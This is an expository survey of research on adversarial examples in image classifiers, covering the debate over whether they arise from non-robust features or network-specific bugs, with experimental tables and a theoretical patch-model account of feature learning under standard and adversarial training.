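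Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns what another has learned by training on its answers. If the first network tends to label green images as frogs, its mistakes include green images labeled "frog", and the second network learns to associate green with frogs. The images can come from a different task. Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

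On this view, the relabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues are another way of copying a network. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but answer that copying a network's features helps on new photographs only if those features are useful, and that they set out to show this usefulness. Wallace also gives an example in which the data contain nothing useful to learn. He trained a small network on 32 random points in the plane with random labels until it classified them all correctly. He then trained a second network on adversarial versions of these points with the wrong labels, and it classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. It had recovered part of the first network's boundary, which reflected only memorized noise.

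The example shows that recovering a boundary is not evidence of useful features when the test points are the ones the first network memorized. The CIFAR-10 test images were new to both networks, so the reply holds there. Still, both relabelled sets provide evidence about the data only through what one trained network learned from it. In the *Distill* exchange, Engstrom and colleagues also discuss more direct evidence from networks that learned to classify images using only fine detail that people can hardly see. These networks show that nearly invisible patterns in natural images can predict the label, although fine detail is not the same thing as non-robust features.

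### Perturbations that teach nothing

The relabelled sets contain perturbations from one method, PGD. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations can fool a network just as well without containing anything a new network can learn from. He reasoned that the gradient an attack follows has two parts. If the attack pushes a dog towards "aeroplane", one part might make the picture bluer, since aeroplanes often appear against the sky. He wanted to keep only the other part, which exploits quirks of the particular network.

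To do this, he trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack lowers the sum

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other networks on the right one. A bluer sky would mislead all eleven networks, so the second term discourages it.

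Nakkiran then tested whether the perturbations fooled a newly trained network that was not used in the attack. He also built a permutation set from them and trained a new network on it. He limited the perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2, which is five times the ℓ2 limit of Ilyas and colleagues.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | After training on the permutation set: correct class | After training on the permutation set: next class |
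|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network he attacked but almost never fooled another. A network trained on the perturbed images learned to predict the permuted labels from the visible content and learned nothing about the correct classes. Nakkiran calls such perturbations bugs because they come from the particular network and not from the data.

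The result also counts against the simplest version of the copying explanation. The labels in Nakkiran's set match the first network's predictions about as often as the labels in a PGD set do. If training on enough of these predictions were sufficient to copy a network, his set would have worked too.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the counterexample. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do or that the data are the only cause. If some do, fixing the bugs in networks would not be enough to remove adversarial examples. They had also trained five network designs on the permutation set, and the designs that learned most from it were fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. They say Nakkiran's results fit the low end of this trend, because the perturbations transfer to almost no other network and networks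 learn almost nothing from them.

Which kind of feature a network mostly follows depends on the attack and its settings, which weakens one argument by Engstrom and colleagues. They say that if PGD added only a slight trace of non-robust features, a network trained on the permutation set would mostly follow the visible content, and theirs did not. But Nakkiran's PGD set with the ℓ∞ limit produced that pattern, with 40.4% of answers following the visible content and 23.7% correct. The 23.7% is still far more than the visible content could produce.

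Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1. Each pixel has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Yet when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became vulnerable later, as its decision boundary bent around individual images to fit the wrong labels.

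Nakkiran uses "reasonable definition" to mean one that depends only on the data. He considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features empty because, under it, every dataset with a robust feature also has non-robust ones. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that has the same values on all the data but changes abruptly as soon as an input moves away from a data point, and that function counts as a useful, non-robust feature. This is a fair objection to treating the existence of non-robust features as a finding in itself. The relabelled datasets also provide evidence that networks learn such features, and that different networks learn similar ones.

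He also noted that, because class names are arbitrary, the original permutation experiment can be reversed by keeping the correct labels and perturbing each training image towards the next class. The labels then match the visible content, but the trained network should systematically confuse the classes. Based on the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, it would assign 43.7% of ordinary test images to the class before the correct one. Someone who could make invisible changes to a training set could ruin a classifier this way without changing any labels.

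### How many perturbations use shared features

If both kinds of perturbation exist, how common is each? Crawford and colleagues measured this by asking whether a perturbation also changes the answers of similar networks. They trained four more networks with the same design and training method as the one under attack, each from different starting weights, and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. Their score for a perturbation is

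JSΔ is the distance between the average outputs for the original and the perturbed image, divided by the typical distance between the average outputs for clean images of the two classes.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means those outputs hardly changed, so the perturbation is a bug of the attacked network.

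Crawford and colleagues checked the score with Nakkiran's attack, which produces low scores by design. Networks trained on its perturbations were about as accurate as guessing, at 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for the permutation. Low-scoring perturbations are also easily disrupted. When the researchers applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples from Nakkiran's attack kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

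They then attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD at different ℓ∞ limits. The table gives each network's robust accuracy and the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10.

| ε | Standard network: robust accuracy | Standard network: score below 0.10 | Adversarially trained network: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network: score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
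| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest radius are bugs, and almost none are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often require smaller changes to the image than features do, and that PGD tends to use features when the radius is large enough. House-number images from the SVHN dataset showed the same trend, with 34.7% of scores below 0.10 at 3/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

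These shares describe the perturbations PGD tends to find, which are only some of those the network is vulnerable to. PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the network's answer has changed, so at a large radius it adds features the attack didn't need. At 3/255 the standard network was already wrong on over 96% of images, and two fifths of the successful attacks barely affected the other networks. At 8/255 PGD hardly ever produces perturbations that don't transfer, but Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images with almost no transfer. Almost every image is therefore vulnerable both to attacks that transfer and to attacks that don't.

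The score also depends on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. A useful pattern that only one of the five networks learned would count as a bug, and a flaw that all five share because of their common design would count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues say the two kinds probably form a continuum, so the threshold of 0.10 is a convention. With a threshold of 0.01, the share of bugs at 1/255 falls from 64.3% to 23.1%.

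A training method that affects only one of the two weaknesses provides better evidence that they are separate. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. In a network trained with SAM, 16.2% of scores at 3/255 were below 0.10, compared with 39.6% without it. Crawford and colleagues then attacked the target network by following the gradients of the other four networks, which steers the attack towards shared features, and measured the perturbation needed to fool the target. Its average ℓ∞ size was 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. SAM thus seems to remove many bugs but leave the non-robust features as fragile as before, while adversarial training also makes attacks through features harder.

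### Features that other learning methods don't pick up

In all of these experiments, both the first network and the new one learn from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under many learning methods. A meaningless mark planted in every training image of one class also predicts the label, but nobody would call it a real feature of the class.

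They tried three methods that learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise.

Li and colleagues ran each method, and ordinary training with labels, on a "robust" and a "non-robust" dataset made by matching representations. For the methods without labels, they then trained a linear classifier on the network's representation, using the same dataset's labels, and tested it on ordinary images. They measured relative usefulness, which is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images.

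On CIFAR-10, robust features kept a relative usefulness of at least 0.791 under all four learning methods. Non-robust features fell as low as 0.307, and scored 0.433 under contrastive learning. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labelled training, 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning, while robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one learning method.

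The low scores better support the narrower conclusion that these methods mostly leave non-robust features out of their representations. The features may still predict the class, because under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's usefulness depends on its correlation with the label, which doesn't change when some method fails to pick it up. The images in the non-robust datasets also differed from ordinary photographs by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm. Training without labels does little to make a network represent such a faint difference, particularly if the task is to reconstruct what is visible.

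Different learning methods rely on different non-robust features. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them classified 60.02% of test images correctly, but a network trained on them with labels classified only 18.71%. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

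Part of this gap comes from the attack's objective. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simplified version that only pushed an image's representation away from its starting point lowered accuracy to 33.20%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

If networks share non-robust features mainly when they learn in the same way, then the data can't fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The learning method also helps determine which predictive patterns a network uses. Engstrom and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2019, writing that some network designs might be unable to learn certain non-robust features.

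### How robust the "robust" dataset is

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test networks trained on "robust" datasets. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.93%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, it was 12.37%. This second test is harder because it allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.87, while the source network had trained against perturbations of up to 0.5. Without random flips and crops of the training images, the 12.37% fell to 4.27%. Networks that learned from a "robust" dataset without labels had almost no robustness. With contrastive learning, for instance, robust accuracy was 0.23%.

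Li and colleagues infer from this that robust features alone can't make a network robust, and they doubt whether anyone can extract truly robust features from real images. Crawford and colleagues found the same shortfall but explain it differently. In their replication, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, while a network trained on the "robust" dataset had 2.0%. If the dataset had removed the non-robust features and left only bugs, most successful attacks on the second network should have had low scores, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Most of the attacks changed features that the network shared with similar networks.

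They then repeated the matching procedure with the network trained on the "robust" dataset. The new images looked like the images the procedure had started from, as in the control of Ilyas and colleagues. If the network had used only robust features, they should have looked like the images they were meant to match. So the network still used non-robust features, although its training set was supposed to make them useless.

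The likely reason is that the original construction assumes descent on the robust network's features leaves all other features unchanged. If robust features consist partly of fragile patterns, as Crawford and colleagues suggest, copying the robust features into an image also copies those patterns, and a new network can use them separately. This makes the name "robust dataset" misleading. The main comparison still holds, since changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25. But the gain nearly disappears at larger radii, where adversarial training still works.

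### A caution from Gaussian data

Simple models make it possible to prove results about these effects, but Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, gives a reason to use them with care. In his model, every input coordinate is like a weak coordinate in the Tsipras model, with a mean of +μ for one class and −μ for the other. He trains a linear classifier adversarially, with an ℓ∞ limit ε that can be larger than μ. When it is, the attack can push a typical input past the midpoint between the classes, so that nearly all the training data look mislabelled.

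The classifier learns the correct rule anyway. With the simplest loss, minus the label times the score, a step of gradient descent changes each weight θ on average by

η(μ − ε) if θ is positive, and η(μ + ε) if θ is negative,

where η is the step size. A positive weight is correct here. When ε is larger than μ, positive weights shrink and negative weights grow, so each weight keeps crossing zero. But the steps up are longer than the steps down. While a weight is negative, the attack pushes the coordinate further towards the correct class, which helps the training. With μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, a weight rises by 1.25 when it is negative and falls by 0.25 when it is positive, so it is positive five sixths of the time.

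Hayes tested this with 100 coordinates, μ = 1 and a noise variance of 1. Test accuracy reached 100% after about ten passes through the data, even when ε was four times μ. Adding up the coordinates cancels most of their noise, as in the Tsipras model, so any classifier with equal positive weights makes almost no mistakes. When ε was ten times μ, accuracy averaged 80–90% for two of the three loss functions he tried, but for the third it swung between 0% and 100% during training.

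As with the permutation set, a classifier learns the right answers from inputs that seem to have the wrong labels, but the cause is different. Every coordinate in Hayes's model is equally fragile, so there is only one kind of feature, and the result comes from an attack that changes direction whenever a weight changes sign. The effect also does not carry over to photographs. When Hayes adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε at 127/255 or 255/255, its test accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing.

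## How standard training comes to rely on non-robust features

Hayes's model can't show whether a network comes to rely on robust or non-robust features. Li and Li's patch model contains both kinds. They took its layout and the design of the network from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), who used them in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* to study why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy.

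### Inputs made of patches

The patch model has k classes, and each class j has a robust feature uⱼ and a non-robust feature vⱼ. Each feature is a vector of d numbers with a 1 in a coordinate of its own and zeros elsewhere, so all 2k features are perpendicular to each other. An input with P patches arises in three steps:

1. Draw the class y, with equal probability for each class.
2. Divide the P patches into robust patches and non-robust patches.
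3. Set each robust patch to αₚu_y + ξₚ and each non-robust patch to βₚv_y + ξₚ, where αₚ and βₚ are positive sizes and ξₚ is random noise.

Each coordinate of the noise ξₚ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so ξₚ has a length of about 1. The feature's size β is similar, so about half of the squared length of a non-robust patch is noise. A network can still detect v_y because the noise points in a random direction, so its overlap with any one feature is only about 1/√d. Li and Li compare robust patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and non-robust patches to textures that blend into the background.

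The attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, which lies between β and α, so it can erase v_y from a patch but not u_y. Each feature occupies a single coordinate, which limits the change in its inner product with the patch to ε. If u_y were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, the same attacker could change that inner product by 10ε.

The model rests on two premises:

- Robust features are stronger: every αₚ is much larger than every βₚ.
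- Non-robust features are denser: the sum of βₚ³ over the non-robust patches is much larger than the sum of αₚ³ over the robust patches.

Because of the cubes, the premises are hard to satisfy together. If the robust feature is r times as strong as the non-robust one, the input needs more than r³ non-robust patches for every robust patch. This means more than 8 for r = 2 and more than 1,000 for r = 10, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 900 different 3-by-3 patches, counting overlapping ones. The formal assumptions also keep P, α and β constant as d grows, so "much larger" can only mean larger by a big constant factor.

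Li and Li also ran a simulation with two classes, d = 100 and ε = 1.2. Each input had 16 patches, one robust with α = 2 and 15 non-robust with β = 1. The sums of cubes are then 8 and 15, so the second premise holds by a factor of less than two. (Whether such sizes also suit the proof about adversarial training is a separate matter.)

### Two networks that both fit the data

Suppose each class has a single neuron with weights wᵢ = γvᵢ, where γ is a large number. Without noise, each of the 15 non-robust patches in the simulation adds about γ to the score of the correct class, for a total of about 15γ, and the other class scores 0. If the weights are wᵢ = γuᵢ instead, the correct class scores about 2γ, all from the one robust patch, and the other class again scores 0. In both cases, the training loss becomes tiny as γ grows. Li and Li proved this with the noise included.

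An attacker can replace v_y with 1.2 times the other class's non-robust feature in all 15 patches. The network that uses v then scores 0 for the correct class and about 18γ for the wrong one. The network that uses u still gives the right answer, as long as the robust features outweigh everything the attacker can add across all the patches.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, using the weak features raises clean accuracy. In the patch model, the robust features alone are enough to classify almost every input, so a network gains very little clean accuracy by using non-robust ones. If a network still learns to use non-robust features under standard training, the cause must be the path that gradient descent takes.

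Li and Li study a network with a nonlinear activation partly because linear classifiers, though easier to analyse, can be misleading. In earlier theory for data made of Gaussian clusters, standard and adversarial training of a linear classifier converge to the same direction when the attack has an ℓ2 limit. That direction has the largest margin, so standard training would already produce a robust classifier, which it doesn't do in practice.

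### What a gradient step adds to a neuron

Let probᵢ(X) be the probability that the network assigns to class i. For the cross-entropy loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weights of neuron r of class i to

wᵢᵣ + η · E[(1[y = i] − probᵢ(X)) · Σₚ σ′(⟨wᵢᵣ, xₚ⟩) · xₚ].

Here 1[y = i] is 1 if the input belongs to class i and 0 otherwise, and σ′ is the slope of the activation. The formula multiplies each patch xₚ by a number, so a step adds multiples of the patches to the neuron's weights, positive for inputs of class i and negative for other inputs.

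Without noise, every patch is a multiple of some feature. Any starting vector is the sum of a part along the features and a remainder R that is perpendicular to all of them. The first step can change only the part along the features. The same is true of the second step and, by induction, of every later one. After t steps, the weights are

wᵢᵣ = A·uᵢ + B·vᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (Cⱼ·uⱼ + Dⱼ·vⱼ) + R.

The coefficients A, B, Cⱼ and Dⱼ change during training, while R keeps its initial value. With two classes there are four features, so for d = 100, R accounts for 96% of the starting vector's squared length on average. R has no effect on noiseless clean inputs because it is perpendicular to every patch, but an attacker can exploit it by adding other directions to a patch.

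Taking the inner product of the update with uᵢ or vᵢ gives a separate rule for each coefficient. Only inputs of class i contain these features, and they make up a share 1/k of the data, so one step adds the following:

- to A: (η/k) · E[(1 − probᵢ) · Σ over robust patches of σ′(αₚA)·αₚ]
- to B: (η/k) · E[(1 − probᵢ) · Σ over non-robust patches of σ′(βₚB)·βₚ]

The averages here are over inputs of class i. Each patch contains only one of the two features, so neither A nor B appears in the other's rule. They affect each other only through probᵢ, which depends on the whole network. A coefficient that starts below zero does not change, because the activation has zero slope there, so about half of the neurons never learn a given feature.

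For the features of other classes the sign is reversed. One step subtracts

(η/k) · E[probᵢ · Σ over robust patches of σ′(αₚCⱼ)·αₚ]

from Cⱼ, now averaging over inputs of class j, and the rule for Dⱼ has the same form. A positive coefficient shrinks towards zero and a negative one doesn't move. These coefficients therefore never grow much beyond their starting size of about 1/√d. Since the activation cubes small inputs, the score of a wrong class is at most about d^(−3/2), ignoring powers of log d. For d = 10,000, that is one millionth.

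With noise, each neuron also picks up a small multiple of the noise in every training patch. If these multiples grew, the network could memorize its training inputs instead of learning features. Li and Li prove that the inner product of a neuron's weights with any training patch's noise stays at about 1/√d, up to powers of log d, which is roughly where it starts. The argument has two parts:

- The noise of a patch occurs in only one of the N training inputs, whereas a feature occurs in about N/k of them. One step therefore adds at most about η/N to the overlap with that noise. The increase also carries the factor 1 − probᵢ, which shrinks as the network learns. Li and Li show that the average of this factor, summed over all steps, is only about 1/η. The scores of training inputs in the same class also stay within a constant factor of each other, so no single input keeps a large loss for long.
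- Each patch's noise overlaps slightly with other patches, by about 1/√d. These overlaps carry the same shrinking factors, so their total effect stays at about 1/√d.

### A race between two squares

At the start of training, all scores are close to 0, so probᵢ is close to 1/k for every input. The inner products are also below the threshold ϱ, where the smoothed ReLU is z³/(3ϱ²) and its slope is z²/ϱ². A robust patch then contributes

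σ′(αA)·α = α³A²/ϱ²

to the growth of A. Two of the three factors of α come from the slope, which is steeper for a stronger patch. The third is there because the step adds the patch itself. Writing g for (η/k)(1 − 1/k)/ϱ², which is the same for both coefficients, each step adds

g · A² · Σα³ to A and g · B² · Σβ³ to B.

In the simulation, the sums are 8 and 15. A quantity that grows in proportion to its square speeds up dramatically. For small steps, A follows the curve

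A(t) = A(0) / (1 − 8g·A(0)·t),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(8g·A(0)). The real coefficient never gets that far, because the activation becomes linear above ϱ, but this is a good estimate of when it takes off. Half of the waiting time goes on the first doubling, a quarter on the second and an eighth on the third. A coefficient can therefore stay tiny for most of the wait and then grow enormously within a few steps.

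B diverges at t = 1/(15g·B(0)). If A and B start equal, A's denominator is then 1 − 8/15 = 7/15, so A has grown only 2.14-fold. The table shows how A's growth by that time depends on the starting values.

| A(0) divided by B(0) | Growth of A by the time B takes off |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 2.14-fold |
| 1.5 | 5-fold |
| 1.8 | 25-fold |
| more than 1.875 | A takes off first |

For A to win, it must start more than 15/8 = 1.875 times ahead.

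The network in the simulation had 100 neurons per class, and their starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, so the largest of the 100 is typically about 0.025. With η = 0.1 and ϱ = 1, g is 0.025, and by the formula the largest B takes off at about step 107. Li and Li trained for 1,000 steps and found that non-robust features dominated throughout standard training.

A single neuron is much less predictable than the network. Among neurons in which A and B both start positive, A starts more than 15/8 times as large as B in about 31%, so on their own these neurons would learn the robust feature. But in the network, the first of a class's coefficients to grow large removes most of the loss that would make the others grow. With 100 neurons, the largest A starts more than 15/8 times as large as the largest B less than 1% of the time. In the theorem, the number of neurons grows with d,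 and the two largest starting values become increasingly similar.

The outcome also depends on the activation. With a power q instead of 3, A grows in proportion to A^(q−1) · Σα^q. For q = 4, which Allen-Zhu and Li used in most of their analysis, the sums in the simulation would be 16 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the robust feature would take off first from equal starts. Li and Li's result covers powers from 3 up to the exponent for which the density premise holds. The simulated data satisfy that premise for 3 but not for 4, so whether non-robust features are "dense" enough depends partly on the network.

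With the ordinary ReLU, whose slope is 1 for all positive inputs, A and B would grow by fixed amounts in the ratio of Σα to Σβ, or 2 to 15. The non-robust feature would still be far ahead, but A would grow steadily. A barely grows in the theory because of the curved part of the smoothed ReLU.

### The tensor power lemma

The formula for A(t) treats training as continuous and the growth rate as constant. Neither is exactly true, so the proof uses the tensor power lemma, which Li and Li took from Allen-Zhu and Li. The lemma is named after the tensor power method, an algorithm that finds the components of a multidimensional array through repeated multiplication and shows the same kind of accelerating growth.

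In their version, x and y are two positive sequences that start small. At each step, x grows by at least ηCx^(q−1) and y by at most ηSCy^(q−1). The rate C may change from step to step as long as both sequences share it and it stays within constant bounds, while S is a fixed number. If

x₀ ≥ y₀ · S^(1/(q−2)) · (1 + a small margin),

then by the time x reaches a given constant size, y is at most a power of log d times its starting value. The margin shrinks like one over a power of log d.

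For the patch model, x is the largest B, y is the largest A, and S is Σα³/Σβ³. With q = 3, the exponent of S is 1, so the condition in the simulation is that B starts slightly above 8/15 of A, the same threshold as in the table. The power of log d allows for close races, such as the 25-fold growth in the table when A starts 1.8 times ahead.

The usual proof follows x through successive stages. *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) contains a version for growth proportional to x², in which each stage is a doubling. It bounds the time to reach a given size by 3/(c·z₀) plus a term logarithmic in z₀, where z₀ is the starting value and c the growth rate. The simple curve gives 1/(c·z₀), so the bound is about three times too large when z₀ is small.

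Other versions cover wide and narrow leads. According to *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2022), if the winner starts further ahead of the threshold by a factor of log d, the loser changes by only a small fraction of its starting value. For narrow leads, the version for convolutional networks in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) shrinks the allowed step size in proportion to the lead, because with large steps the sequence that is behind could jump ahead.

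### Why the robust feature does not catch up

Once the largest B reaches ϱ/β, its neuron is in the linear part of the activation, where the slope is 1, so B grows by a roughly constant amount per step. Li and Li show that the score of the correct class then reaches log d after on the order of log(d)/η more steps. Meanwhile, the largest A is still around 1/√d, and its growth depends on its square, so it would need on the order of √d/η steps, up to powers of log d, to grow by a constant factor. For d = 10,000, log d is about 9 and √d is 100.

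By then the loss is small, which slows all further learning. Both growth rules contain the factor 1 − probᵢ, the probability the network assigns to wrong classes. With two classes, d = 100 and the other score at 0, this factor is about 1% when the correct score is log d ≈ 4.6, and about 0.01% when the correct score is twice that. Each further increase of log d in the score therefore takes about d times as many steps as the last. After any number of steps polynomial in d, the score is still of order log d and the largest A is still about 1/√d, up to powers of log d.

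The robust feature remains just as useful, but it stays unlearned because the network already classifies the inputs correctly and confidently, which leaves almost no gradient. Learning never stops completely, and the theorem doesn't cover super-polynomial training times.

Allen-Zhu and Li had described the same effect with equally strong features. In their simplest example, 80% of the inputs of a class contain two features, 10% contain only one of them and 10% only the other. A network quickly learns one feature, which is enough to classify 90% of the inputs. Those inputs then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other feature. The network instead memorizes these remaining inputs from their noise, so it reaches 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new inputs.

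In that example, the random starting weights determine which feature a network learns, so different networks learn different features and averaging their outputs recovers both. In the patch model, the sums of cubes favour the non-robust feature from almost every start, so averaging several networks should not bring the robust features back. Every input in the patch model also contains the non-robust feature of its class, so no inputs are left over. Training images without that feature would keep a high loss for longer, but the example suggests that a network might memorize them if there were only a few.

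### An attack that needs no access to the network

The theorem of Li and Li on standard training describes the network after a number of steps that is polynomial in d, divided by η. For sufficiently large d, with high probability:

- The network classifies every training input correctly, and its error rate on new inputs is o(1).
- Its error rate is still o(1) on new inputs whose robust features have been set to zero.
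- A perturbation built from non-robust features makes it misclassify a share 1 − o(1) of new inputs.

These results come from a large gap between the coefficients. The largest B in each class is of order log d, while the largest A is about 1/√d, up to powers of log d.

The attack picks a wrong class y′ at random. It leaves the robust patches alone and adds

δₚ = −βₚ·v_y + ε·v_y′

to each non-robust patch. This erases the true class's non-robust feature and puts that of the wrong class in its place. One coordinate changes by βₚ and another by ε, so the perturbation stays within the ℓ∞ limit.

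Suppose that each class in the simulated data has one active neuron with B = 1 and A = 0.05, and leave out the noise and the remainder R. On a clean input, the 15 non-robust patches each add 1/3 to the score of the correct class, for a total of 5, while the robust patch adds 0.0003. After the attack, the non-robust patches add nothing to the correct class and 0.53 each to the wrong one, for a total of 8. The robust patch still points to the correct class at its full strength of 2, but the 0.0003 it adds is too small to change the prediction.

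To build this perturbation, an attacker must know the true class, the non-robust features and their sizes in each patch, but doesn't need the network's weights, gradients or even outputs. Li (2025) calls such perturbations "model-independent" in *Theoretical Understanding of Adversarial Examples*, a talk on this and related work. The formula is not a practical attack on real images, because their non-robust features are unknown.

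The theorem supports the feature account of transfer, since two networks that start from independent random weights will, with high probability, both learn the same non-robust features. An attacker with only one of the networks can still find directions useful for attacking the other, because these features make up a large part of the trained weights. Li and Li say more cautiously that their result could help explain transfer.

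The theorem proves this only for networks of one design that learn from the same kind of data by the same method. It is therefore consistent with the poor transfer that Li, Wang and colleagues found between learning methods, and with perturbations that fool only one network, like those Nakkiran made. An attack that follows a network's gradient adds multiples of that network's weight vectors to the patches, and these vectors include the remainder R, which is different in every network.

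The timing of transfer fits the model less well. While B is small, R makes up most of each weight vector, so the gradients of two networks should be largely unrelated until B grows large. In BenShmuel's experiments with real networks, the perturbations began to align almost from the start. The smoothed ReLU may explain some of this difference, because its slope is close to zero for small inputs, which delays the growth of B. With an ordinary ReLU, B would grow at full speed from the first step.

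## Which features real networks learn, and in what order

In the patch model, non-robust features grow faster early in standard training, and the robust ones then stay almost unlearned. Li and Li looked for the same pattern in image networks. They couldn't read A and B directly from such a network, so they measured its *feature learning accuracy*, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly when the inputs contain only one kind of feature. In the patch model, replacing every u or every v with zeros produces these inputs. For photographs, they changed images to match an original's representation in a trained network, much as Ilyas and colleagues did for their "robust" dataset and its control. Using an adversarially trained network gives "robust" data, and using a standard network gives "non-robust" data.

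The networks were a ResNet-18 for MNIST and a larger WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on "non-robust" data | Accuracy on "robust" data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
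| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

All three standard networks did better on the non-robust data, as the theory predicts, though by only 8.5 points on SVHN. They also learned far more about robust features than the theory allows. In the theorem, the largest A stays near its random starting value, but the standard CIFAR-10 network classified 61.26% of the robust images correctly, six times the rate of guessing.

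Li and Li conclude that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and strengthens robust ones. On CIFAR-10, the evidence mostly supports the claim about suppression. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust data by 81 points, to about chance, but raised accuracy on the robust data by less than seven points.

### Attacks aimed at one kind of feature

Li and Li also built attacks from each kind of feature. They took a CIFAR-10 image X and a random image X′ of the target class, and used PGD to make

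‖G(X + Δ) − G(X′)‖₂

as small as possible, with every coordinate of Δ at most 8/255. Here G is the representation of a reference network, which was never the network under attack. A standard reference network gives the non-robust-feature attack, and an adversarially trained one gives the robust-feature attack. The table shows how often each attack produced the target class.

| Network attacked | Features used | Cat to dog | Dog to cat | Car to plane | Plane to car |
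|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Non-robust | 71.41% | 80.36% | 54.08% | 76.74% |
| Standard | Robust | 11.30% | 9.58% | 1.24% | 2.63% |
| Adversarially trained | Non-robust | 9.60% | 15.16% | 0.34% | 0.40% |
| Adversarially trained | Robust | 19.38% | 26.00% | 2.64% | 1.96% |

Li and Li infer that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features. The top row supports this for standard networks. The second row is weaker evidence than it seems, because adversarial training selects features that a perturbation of 8/255 can't change much. An attack on those features would mostly fail even against a standard network that relied on them heavily.

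### The network that defines "non-robust"

Both experiments are partly circular because a standard network defines which features count as non-robust. Matching its representation copies everything in its last hidden layer, including any robust features it has learned. A second standard network with similar features should do well on such images whatever their mix of robust and non-robust features, so the 91.79% result may show little more than that two standard networks are similar.

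The 10.88% for the adversarially trained network has a similar problem. If the matching starts from an unrelated image, as in the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, the result still looks like that image to a person. A network trained to ignore small changes will classify it by its visible content, which is unrelated to the label, so its accuracy will be close to chance.

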